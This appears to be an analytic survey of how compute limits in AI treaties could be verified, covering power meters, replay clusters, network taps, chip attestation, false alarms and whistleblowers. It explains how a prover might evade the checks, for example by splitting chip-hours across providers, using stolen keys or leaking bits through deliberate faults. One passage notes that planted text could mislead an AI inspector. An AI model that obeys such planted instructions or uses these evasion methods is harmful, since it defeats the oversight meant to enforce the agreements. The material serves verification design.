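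A prover could also split its work among several cloud providers. Ansari notes that these companies already keep detailed records of the chips and hours each customer uses, but each set of records covers only one provider and leaves out machines that a company owns. Suppose a rule requires a report when a customer reaches 100,000 chip-hours. A customer that bought 30,000 from each of four providers would use 120,000 without triggering a report, even if every provider's log were accurate and complete. To detect this, the verifier would need to combine the records and link the accounts to the same customer.

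### An adversary that looks for the shared flaw

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that some basic lessons from reliability research also apply to deliberate attacks. But checks miss a larger share of deliberate failures, because an attacker looks for difficult inputs and uses only those, whereas a faulty program fails when one happens to arrive. In the example with easy and hard violations, three checks together missed about 10% of all violations, but they would miss 51% if the prover committed only the hard kind.

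The verifier assigns a 5% chance to a common cause, such as the prover having stolen a key, but the prover knows whether it has the key. Without it, the prover faces a 99.2% chance of detection and will usually be deterred. If the prover cheats only when it has the key, the three checks will miss every violation that takes place, even though the verifier has calculated a joint miss rate of 5.8%.

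Rehearsal on a replica gives the prover similar knowledge about attacks that do not depend on a stolen secret. Cankaya replies that every real attack must still get past all the layers, and a calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the prover has rehearsed until it can evade each of three unrelated layers 99% of the time. It would have about a 97% chance of getting past all three on a given day. If the covert project required a fresh attack every day for 100 days, the prover would have only about a 5% chance of never being caught.

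Repeating a check helps a lot when each attempt to cheat brings a new risk of detection, as when the prover has to bribe a guard or tamper with a sealed box again. It helps much less against a flaw that persists. A stolen key that works on the first day will probably work on the hundredth. An undeclared facility may be easiest to detect during construction and much harder once it is running.

The verifier can make persistent flaws less useful by replacing keys and devices at unpredictable times and by choosing samples at random, since a prover cannot learn future random choices from a replica. It can also choose checks that the same trick is unlikely to defeat. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, applies this idea to software by running deliberately different variants of a program on the same input and watching for divergence, so an attacker has to compromise every variant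 with that one input. In a data centre, a prover might overstate the length of a job to account for the electricity that covert work used. A replay that measured how much computing the job needed would contradict the declaration, while a shorter declared length would leave some of the electricity unexplained.

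## Combined designs and the trust that remains in them

A verifier with several instruments can use one to settle what another leaves uncertain. Power metering is the best-measured example, because Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much covert work could still go unnoticed after each added check. With a meter and a confirmed number format, a verifier can still miss covert work equal to 1.16 times what an A100 could do in the same period. Adding a new measurement of the declared work and two assumptions about the prover lowers that figure to 0.059.

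### A power meter with added checks

Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Step | β | What the verifier observes | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the meter and confirm the number format | 1.16 | Total energy | Another method has shown that the declared work ran in that format |
| Re-run the declared work | 0.34 | Energy per operation on its own chip | It knows the prover's clock speed and where the chip kept its data, and the two machines use nearly the same energy |
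| Restrict covert work to parts of a language model | 0.071 | Nothing new | The prover has no cheaper work worth doing |
| Narrow the range of overhead power | 0.059 | Nothing new | The prover's chip stays warm throughout |

The meter is weak mainly because honest 16-bit work can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. A verifier that re-runs the work on the same data can measure the figure directly. Its chip won't match the prover's exactly, so Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules. In their formula, this reduces the slope *s* from 2.14 to about 0.10:

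*maximum β = 2 × (0.10 + 0.26)/(0.10 + 2) ≈ 0.34*

The value of 0.05 was chosen after comparing several A100s, which differed by slightly less. If the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer, the difference might be 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to 0.54.

Re-running the work adds very little to the format check unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the prover's chip, which can change the energy per operation by an estimated factor of 1.5. Suppose a job uses 1.6 picojoules per operation at the slowest clock speed and 2.4 at the fastest. Without the clock speed, the verifier has to allow for a range of 0.8 picojoules instead of 0.05, and β comes out at about 1.0.

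The verifier could learn the clock speed in three ways, none of which is ready to use. The chip could sign a report of its own clock, but the verifier would be relying on attestation again, which it installed the meter to avoid. The site could agree to fix its clocks, but somebody would have to check that it had. An antenna beside the rack, the untested idea described earlier, would preserve the meter's independence.

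For the step from 0.34 to 0.071, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy useful covert work takes. They took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on values from real text. Two versions used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, whereas multiplying zeros used about 0.5. Energy that would be enough for five covert operations on zeros is therefore enough for only one of these.

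No instrument confirms that the prover would choose such work, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computing costs this much energy. If the prover found useful work at 1 picojoule per operation, perhaps with a model whose numbers were mostly zeros, the final β would be about 0.15 instead of 0.059. They also consider the assumption that a covert training run would use a 16-bit format because 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a leading model. With re-execution, this gives a β of 0.23.

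The last step narrows the range of possible overhead. The original range included a cold card with no program loaded, which drew 62.9 watts. A chip that is busy with declared and covert work all day cannot be in that state, so Kimpson and colleagues drop those readings, and the width of the range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. A trusted sensor that measured overhead on site could halve β again, to 0.030.

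In the data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a β of 0.34 would let the prover perform 10^26 covert operations in about 340 days, so the meter and re-execution would narrowly fail to enforce the looser limit over a year. With a β of 0.059, that many operations would take more than five years, but 10^24 would take only about 20 days. These figures are illustrative, because the bound describes a single A100 and nobody has derived one for a whole data centre. The example also assumes chips that perform 10^15 operations per second. With A100s, the 20 days would become 63. For the faster chips, enforcing the strict limit requires a β of about 0.003, almost 20 times lower than the full set of checks and assumptions achieves.

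### One challenge through MIRI's design

A meter can only help establish how much computing took place, but Cankaya also wants to verify rules about what the computing is used for. The hardest violation he considers is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden task, such as a covert influence campaign. Permitted and forbidden uses of the same model can require the same number of operations and the same energy, so he wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model.

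His system collects evidence through the taps and the prover's stored data, and later evaluates a small part of it in a guarded room inside the data centre. The evaluation runs on the three replay clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party.

Suppose the verifier challenges the stretch of hashes that contains the customer's contract and its summary. It sends the request into the room over a fibre that is one-way because the sending device has no receiver and the receiving device has no laser. Splitters on the fibre let the prover watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.

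The prover then supplies the stored traffic, its list of what each hash covers, and the settings needed to repeat the run. More splitters send identical copies to all the clusters. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the packets into the customer's request and the model's answer, and repeats the computation. It also checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was permitted.

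The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. If they find no problem, the output might be just the hashes that the verifier asked about. If they find a violation, the output could also include the hashes of the suspicious data. The output leaves over the same kind of cleaned and copied link that carries the taps' hashes.

Because all clusters must agree, neither the verifier nor the prover has to trust the other's chips. A verifier whose own cluster works correctly will not receive a false "pass", because that cluster would not agree to it. A prover whose own cluster works correctly can stop the other clusters from sending out its secrets.

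The same rule gives each party a veto. A prover's cluster could disagree with every finding of a violation and prevent its release. In Cankaya's design a disagreement starts an investigation, so the prover could not do this often without attracting attention. The third party's verdict might help investigators work out which cluster was at fault. But the equipment alone cannot settle the dispute, and Cankaya leaves the procedure for settling it to later work.

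### What the clusters have in common

Cankaya wants the clusters to use independently sourced parts and share as little code as possible, so that they don't have a flaw in common. The earlier systems he cites offer only partial evidence that this works. The SAFER PATH proposal was to spread a computation over different processors in case some contained hidden circuits, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. TrustGuard uses a much simpler device to check an untrusted processor's results before releasing them. That device took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but users must trust it.

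The clusters in Cankaya's room still share some parts. One device has to send the data into the fibre before the splitters copy it, and he lists the security of that step as an open problem. The room also needs a power supply that carries no hidden signals.

The screening software could be another shared weakness. The clusters might use an AI "inspector" to read the records of a long conversation and judge its purpose. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model and had it use chip telemetry to tell training from inference and estimate a model's size. An inspector that reads text would face a harder problem, because the prover or its accomplices could write instructions into the text to mislead it. If all three clusters ran the same inspector, one such text might fool them all.

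Storing the evidence gives the verifier some protection against this, because the verifier can later re-examine old records with better software. A prover that fools today's inspector could still be caught by a future one. Re-examination is possible only while the prover still has the data, although failing to produce it would count as a failed challenge.

Cankaya would replace the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. He estimates that, for 200,000 GPUs running a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 extra GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at the speed Sun and colleagues reported for zkLLM. If none failed in a day, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. If proving time continued to grow with the square root of model size, the same GPUs would produce about a tenth as many proofs for a model 100 times larger,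 raising that limit to 0.28%. The verifier would no longer need a trusted machine in the prover's building, but it would still need the taps to find undeclared requests.

### Why not use one chip that both sides trust

A single chip trusted by everyone would make many of these checks unnecessary. Cankaya rejects the idea, partly because of experience with verifying nuclear warheads. An inspector can check whether a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal design secrets. Arms-control researchers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurements in isolation and show the inspector only a simple result.

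One such system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect in full, and it output a "go" or "no-go". Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. The host country needs to know that such a device will not leak the measurements, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged it to approve a fake. Nothing more complex than a minimal chip has yet satisfied both sides, and one review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

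Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could secretly sabotage a chip by altering only its dopants, the impurities that control how transistors behave. This change adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

Replaying an AI model takes far more complex hardware than checking a radiation spectrum, and the screening software has to change when the rules change. Cankaya therefore keeps the information barrier's restricted output but gives each side its own processor. The only parts both sides must trust are optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures, none of which contains a processor. Either side could remove a splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory if spares were ready.

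These parts are useful only if they stay where the inspectors put them. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters, and any equipment they touch. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals.

The design requires less trust in chip factories but more in guards and inspectors. Leaks from the evaluation room are the greatest danger for the prover. A hidden channel of a few bits per second at the main servers would be too slow to smuggle out a large model. In the evaluation room, however, the verifier's own programmable machines process the prover's secrets, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, so strict guarding is feasible. A country with many data centres would have to guard many such rooms or send confidential data to a shared one.

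The prover might also intercept the hashes on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, which would expose any gap. He has not specified where to put the verifier's receiving equipment, how to install the taps securely or how to power them. A flaw introduced during installation could last for years, however good the later challenges are.

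### Six layers and how separate they are

Baker and colleagues take a broader approach, with six layers that are each meant to work alone. The table shows how the three technical layers would address the four subgoals.

| Subgoal | Chip-based layer | Network-tap layer | Sensor layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work is accurate | Certificates signed by the chips | Comparison of traffic with the declaration | Re-execution of random parts |
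| Declared work obeys the rule | Tests run in the chips' protected mode | Tests on trusted clusters | Tests on trusted clusters |
| No undeclared work on known chips | Certificates that the operator cannot suppress | Search for unexplained traffic | Power and other physical measurements |
| No hidden data centres | Chips that refuse to run forbidden work | Tracking of chips, or servers that refuse forbidden work | Whichever of those two the network-tap layer does not use |

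The technical layers are most clearly separate when they are used to detect undeclared work on known chips. Signed certificates, network traffic and electricity use are different kinds of evidence, and a covert job would have to go undetected in all three. But as the power calculations showed, the sensor layer is of little use without re-execution and a reliable clock reading, and that reading might have to come from the chip.

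The network-tap layer may not be able to check the accuracy of declared work on its own. The strongest taps would record everything that passes between AI chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign equipment beside or inside the chip package, and the verifier would then depend on those manufacturers. Taps farther from the chips could be installed sooner but would record less of the traffic. Baker and colleagues think such taps might be more a supplement to re-execution than an independent guarantee. In that case, a failure of re-execution would weaken both layers.

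Re-execution can also depend on the prover's chip supplier. To reproduce a result or estimate how much power it should take, the verifier may want the same type of chip as the prover, and that type could contain a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover adapt its code to run on chips that the verifier trusts. The prover's chips could also be imitated in software, but one of the experts they interviewed warned that this could take 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya's program for CPUs has a much smaller overhead, but it imitates only the rounding. Making a few corrected chips for the verifier alone would also be possible, and far cheaper than replacing all of the prover's.

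The overlap is clearest in the tests of whether work obeys the rule. Baker and colleagues list only one technical method outside the chips, running the tests on trusted clusters. Building separate clusters for the tap and sensor layers would remove the shared equipment, but if both layers used the same test questions, a model trained to pass them would get past both.

The methods for finding hidden data centres share some gaps. A chip that blocks forbidden work is useful even in a hidden data centre, but only if the manufacturer built that feature in. The verifier would still need to find older chips and any factories producing unrestricted ones, probably with satellite images and human sources. Tracking chips from the factory similarly leaves out those already sold. Locked servers need a way to detect forbidden work, and Baker and colleagues would use the taps, sensors and replays for this,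 so a flaw in those methods could affect the locked servers too.

The number of independent technical layers therefore depends on how states build the equipment. If they use one chip supplier, one set of clusters and distant taps, they will have little more than one independent layer. With separate suppliers, clusters and test questions, they will have closer to three. Baker and colleagues describe all three technical layers as achievable eventually and list unsolved problems for each. The three layers that rely on people need none of this equipment, so their failures are the least likely to coincide with a technical failure.

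### The case for better chips first

Some of this effort might be better spent on the chips. A chip has direct access to its own code and data, while taps and meters can only support inferences about what it did. Baker and colleagues expect that chip-based checks could eventually have the smallest margins of error. Small margins would matter most for a strict limit like 10^24 operations. The acceptable margin will probably shrink, because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing.

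Chip-based checks could also work in places that outside instruments cannot reach. A chip that needs regular permission to run would be hard to use in a secret data centre. In one proposal described by Ansari, GPUs would fall to 1% of their normal performance when their licence expired. Known servers could also check a chip's location by sending it signed messages and timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen such servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

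The security record of existing chips is the main argument against this approach. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. Security researchers told them that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The companies also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security, since stronger protection can slow a chip down or delay its release.

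Ansari replies that chips need only reveal tampering, not prevent it. He also argues that even a state could not practically open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, and that sabotage in the factory is a more serious danger. This argument is good for attacks that require cutting into each chip, but weaker for attacks like TEE.fail, which need only a short time with each server.

Separate security devices offer a compromise, because a small device is easier to inspect than a fast AI chip and its designers need not sacrifice security for speed. Ansari suggests using the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and a sealed processor beside the AI chip for international agreements. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through that processor, and nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the work. Rival states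 would also have to agree on who made the processor, a problem the nuclear researchers could not solve. A regulator and a domestic company may both accept the same supplier, so better chips are a more promising first investment for them.

### Cost, readiness and time

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

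| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Attestation | Near-term with commercial technology, requires research for use against states |
| Proof of training, including replay | Requires research |
| Operation counters built into chips | Requires research |
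| Sealed processor that monitors the AI chip | Requires research |
| Training runs that need approval from several governments | Speculative |

The ratings describe whether engineers can build and install a mechanism, not how useful it is. Power meters, for example, are in the top category despite their β of 1.16. The taxonomy's 20 mechanisms don't include network taps separate from the chips, so it doesn't directly rate Cankaya's design.

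Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware and takes weeks or months to deploy. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, the GPUs in the 10,000-GPU data centre would cost $300 million, so the equipment would have to cost less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. These figures are targets, not estimates of the system's cost, and they exclude the cost of years of guarding and inspection.

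Many of the parts are already on sale, including splitters and equipment for recording network traffic, but others need development. A treaty would probably require a purpose-built device to scrub packet headers, since the most advanced existing scrubber runs on a programmable network switch whose supply chain a rival state might not trust.

The cost of the six layers depends on how precise the measurements must be. The smallest margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for covert work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start first because they need little new technology.

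Replacing chips would be the most expensive option. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. States could avoid most of this cost by waiting for operators to buy new chips anyway, but based on the development and adoption times that Ansari cites, secure chips would then become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work started at the end of 2026.

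Published tests cover only parts of these combinations. If Amodo's pilot succeeds, it will show that taps and replay can work together on one rack. A conclusion about a whole site also depends on the guards and on there being no hidden cables or unlisted buildings, which the pilot would not test.

A long wait for secure chips also carries a political risk. Ansari points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives the governments that oversee them unusual power to require new security features. China is investing heavily in its own production. If it catches up before those features are widespread, other governments will no longer be able to impose them on most of the world's new chips. A registry of new chips would also become harder to keep complete. Taps and meters depend less on this power because technicians can add them to chips from any factory.

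## False alarms, disputed findings and human sources

When a tap, a meter or a replay cluster raises an alarm, someone has to decide what it means. The verifier will catch the most violations if it investigates whenever even one check raises an alarm, but it will then have to deal with false alarms from every check.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose three checks each assess a data centre once a month, and each wrongly raises an alarm in 2% of honest months. If their errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

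*1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059*

or 5.9%. Over a year, an honest site would have about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm. A country with 20 such sites would face about 14 false alarms a year.

Replays have the same problem. Suppose 0.1% of honest records fail to replay, perhaps because the operator logged the wrong batch size. In 3,000 replays, the verifier should expect three mismatches and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An operator that had no innocent mismatches but falsified 0.1% of its records would produce mismatches at the same rate.

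If the verifier knows how often an honest operator's records mismatch, it can set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms. With 3,000 replays and three expected honest mismatches, a threshold of eight would produce a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the operator falsifies 0.1% of its records, the expected count rises only to six, and the verifier will catch it about 26% of the time. With 30,000 replays and a threshold of 44, the verifier would catch it about 99% of the time, still with about 1% false alarms.

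Cankaya wants tests before deployment to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A prover planning to cheat would have a reason to make its equipment look unreliable during those tests, because a higher agreed error rate would hide more false records.

Some excuses are easy to check against known error rates. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found up to about one error per billion device-hours, and the other found up to about thirty. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 GPUs would have fewer than three such errors a year, if each GPU counts as one device. Cosmic rays would therefore not be a very convincing explanation for three mismatches in 3,000 replays. A software error or a wrongly recorded setting would be a more plausible innocent explanation.

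### Who can raise or block an alarm

The verifier can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when more than one check flags a violation. The table assumes three unrelated checks that each miss 20% of violations and have a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations missed | False alarms | Power of a party that controls one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check objects | 0.8% | 5.9% | Can raise an alarm alone but cannot block one |
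| Two of three object | 10.4% | 0.12% | Can do neither alone |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.0008% | Can block every alarm |

When cheating is rare, the difference in false alarms matters a lot. Suppose the prover cheats in ten out of 1,000 assessments. If any single check can raise an alarm, the verifier catches all ten on average but also gets 58 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real. If two checks must flag a problem, the verifier catches nine and gets about one false alarm.

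The figures that favor the two-of-three rule assume that nobody manipulates the checks. In Cankaya's evaluation room, one replay cluster belongs to the prover. If that cluster never reports a violation, a violation is caught only if both of the others report it, and the share missed rises from 10.4% to 36%. The third party's cluster then effectively decides every dispute.

In Cankaya's design, by contrast, any disagreement among the clusters starts an investigation, so the prover's veto covers only what leaves the room.

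Finding a neutral third party may be difficult. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines verification in 31 past agreements and finds that in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties checked each other. In multilateral agreements the share was 53%, and treaty bodies or outside organisations did the checking in the rest.

### Fault, mistake or deceit

A failed comparison does not show what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. His examples of possible causes are a cosmic ray flipping a bit, evaluation software misjudging an unusual case, and a deliberate attempt at evasion.

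Plausible excuses weaken deterrence because they lower the chance of exposure. The company in the earlier example has $10 million to gain from cheating and $200 million to lose if exposed, so any chance of exposure above 5% deters it. Suppose the verifier has a 20% chance of noticing the violation, but the company can pass off four out of five such findings as malfunctions. The chance of exposure is then 4%, which is too low to deter the company.

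Treating every mismatch as a deliberate violation would be just as damaging. A state falsely accused 14 times a year would have little reason to stay in the agreement, and less reason to comply if it expected to be punished anyway. Cankaya expects such an agreement to collapse quickly. He cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

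Even when deceit is clear, the verifier may not know who was responsible. A customer might have deceived its cloud provider, or a company might have acted without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations, because they should notice problems sooner than a foreign verifier would. Reporting a violation suggests that they were not part of it. Failing to report one suggests complicity, but it could also mean that a government supervised its companies badly.

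### From a repeated test to an inspection

A staged response lets the verifier start with cheap steps that accuse nobody and escalate only if the doubt remains.

| Step | What published proposals specify | What they leave to negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Redo computations that show large discrepancies | How many failures count as a finding |
| Use a different method | Separate clusters, taps and meters | Which result counts if they conflict |
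| Ask for an explanation and take more samples | A standing commission of experts, and more checks on the suspect site or staff | Deadlines and sample sizes |
| Disclose more | Longer test results, then human review of the records | How much information may leak |
| Inspect on site | Short-notice visits, possibly approved by an international judge | Who can demand a visit, and on what evidence |
| Pause the machines | An emergency measure during an investigation | Who pays if the prover is innocent |

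If a record fails its first replay but passes a second, a temporary fault probably caused the failure. If it fails again in the same way, the verifier can try a replay program written by another team, or compare the record with the power readings from that time. The verifier can then replay 300 more records from the same server, which gives about a 95% chance of finding another mismatch if at least 1% of the server's records are false. A defective chip could also cause several mismatches on one server, so the verifier would want to test the chip too.

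Further disclosure reduces the prover's secrecy. Baker and colleagues point out that even a few kilobytes of test output could reveal an algorithm or a little training data. They would let the prover's own employees examine the records first, and let the verifier read the prover's code only as a last resort.

On-site inspection requires a government willing to demand it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so. Uppsala University (2026) argues that governments don't demand these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, and proposes that anomalies in computing use should trigger inspections automatically.

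With an automatic trigger, no state has to make the accusation, but the false-alarm rate matters even more. The country with 20 sites would face about 14 unnecessary inspections a year if any one of the three checks could trigger an inspection, and about one every three or four years if two had to raise an alarm.

A pause would stop any violation in progress on known machines, but pausing 10,000 GPUs would lose $480,000 worth of computing a day at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Otherwise, a prover could split a large violation into many small ones, each too doubtful to punish.

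Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably distinguish technical error from malice. His design doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. Some evidence will fit both explanations, and negotiators will have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when they disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, whose ban would have required intrusive verification.

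### Faults that carry information

A verifier could also use deliberate faults to steal secrets. Its cluster in the evaluation room has access to the prover's confidential data but cannot send any out directly. The verifier can program the cluster to give a wrong answer whenever a chosen bit of that data is 1. The clusters then disagree and no result leaves the room, which tells the verifier outside that the bit is 1. A normal result means the bit is 0, so each challenge can reveal one bit.

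Cankaya's proposed quota of faults, which draws on earlier work by Yen and Joye, limits this leak. Without such a budget, a device could leak 3,000 bits over 3,000 challenges. With a budget of three faults, it could still choose which challenges to spoil. There are about 4.5 billion possible patterns, so it could convey

*log₂(4.5 billion) ≈ 32 bits*

After eight such rounds, it could have leaked a 256-bit encryption key. If the verifier had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model weights, it could then decrypt them. The prover would be safer if the room released only the number of failures after each round. With up to three faults, that number can only be zero, one, two or three, which conveys just two bits.

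The budget must also allow for accidental failures. If 0.1% of challenges fail by accident, an honest device will exceed a budget of three failures about 35% of the time. A budget of seven reduces this to about 1% but raises the possible leak to about 69 bits if the verifier can see which challenges failed. Cankaya lists the acceptable amount of leakage as an open question.

### What people can add

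Human sources are most valuable when the technical checks share a flaw. In the earlier example, three checks with a possible common cause of failure missed 5.8% of violations, and adding a fourth check with the same weakness lowered this only to 5.2%. Adding instead a whistleblower programme that exposed only 30% of violations would lower the 5.8% to about 4%, provided the programme's failures were unrelated to the shared flaw.

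Exploiting a hardware flaw requires people who could disclose it. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that only a handful of groups in the United States do very good research on attacking hardware, and said that they know one another. Another said that altering an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people at the manufacturer. A verifier could give these people a safe way to report what they know.

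### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is useful only if they understand what is happening, can reach the verifier and tell the truth. Large projects have more potential witnesses. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. If 100 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is just under 10%. But a state can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and threaten them all, so their decisions would not be independent.

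Anonymous internet tools offer little protection to someone whose employer watches the room or has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a building guarded by the verifier. All visits would last the same amount of time so that whistleblowers would not stand out. Employees could also check their employer's declarations about their own work. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that a declared training run never took place.

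Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would make threats against relatives less effective. He also cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Rewards for reports may lead some people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a report independently. But if the technical checks share a flaw, they may fail to confirm a true report, and investigators would then need documents or other witnesses.

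### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews let inspectors question employees who have not volunteered information. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Contradictions between accounts can expose a lie, although a well-rehearsed group might avoid them. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this oversight could also intimidate the researcher.

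Lie detectors are a doubtful remedy. The CIA and NSA require polygraph examinations for all their staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He would still fund research on lie detection and use weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Lie detectors could also raise many false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would flag about 63 of Gemini's 1,254 contributors if all were honest.

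National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and trace payments for rented chips without the prover's cooperation. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START allow the parties to monitor each other by national means and forbid interference with that monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

An intelligence agency may be unable to show other countries its evidence without exposing its source, so they have to trust an accuser that could be mistaken or lying. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each wants to catch the other. But this rivalry also gives each a reason to exaggerate.

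Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. For some violations, there may be few alternatives to human sources. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms and techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict such research and verify compliance through methods such as intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

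Automation could make these human sources less useful. Scher expects that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, so a secret project might need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.
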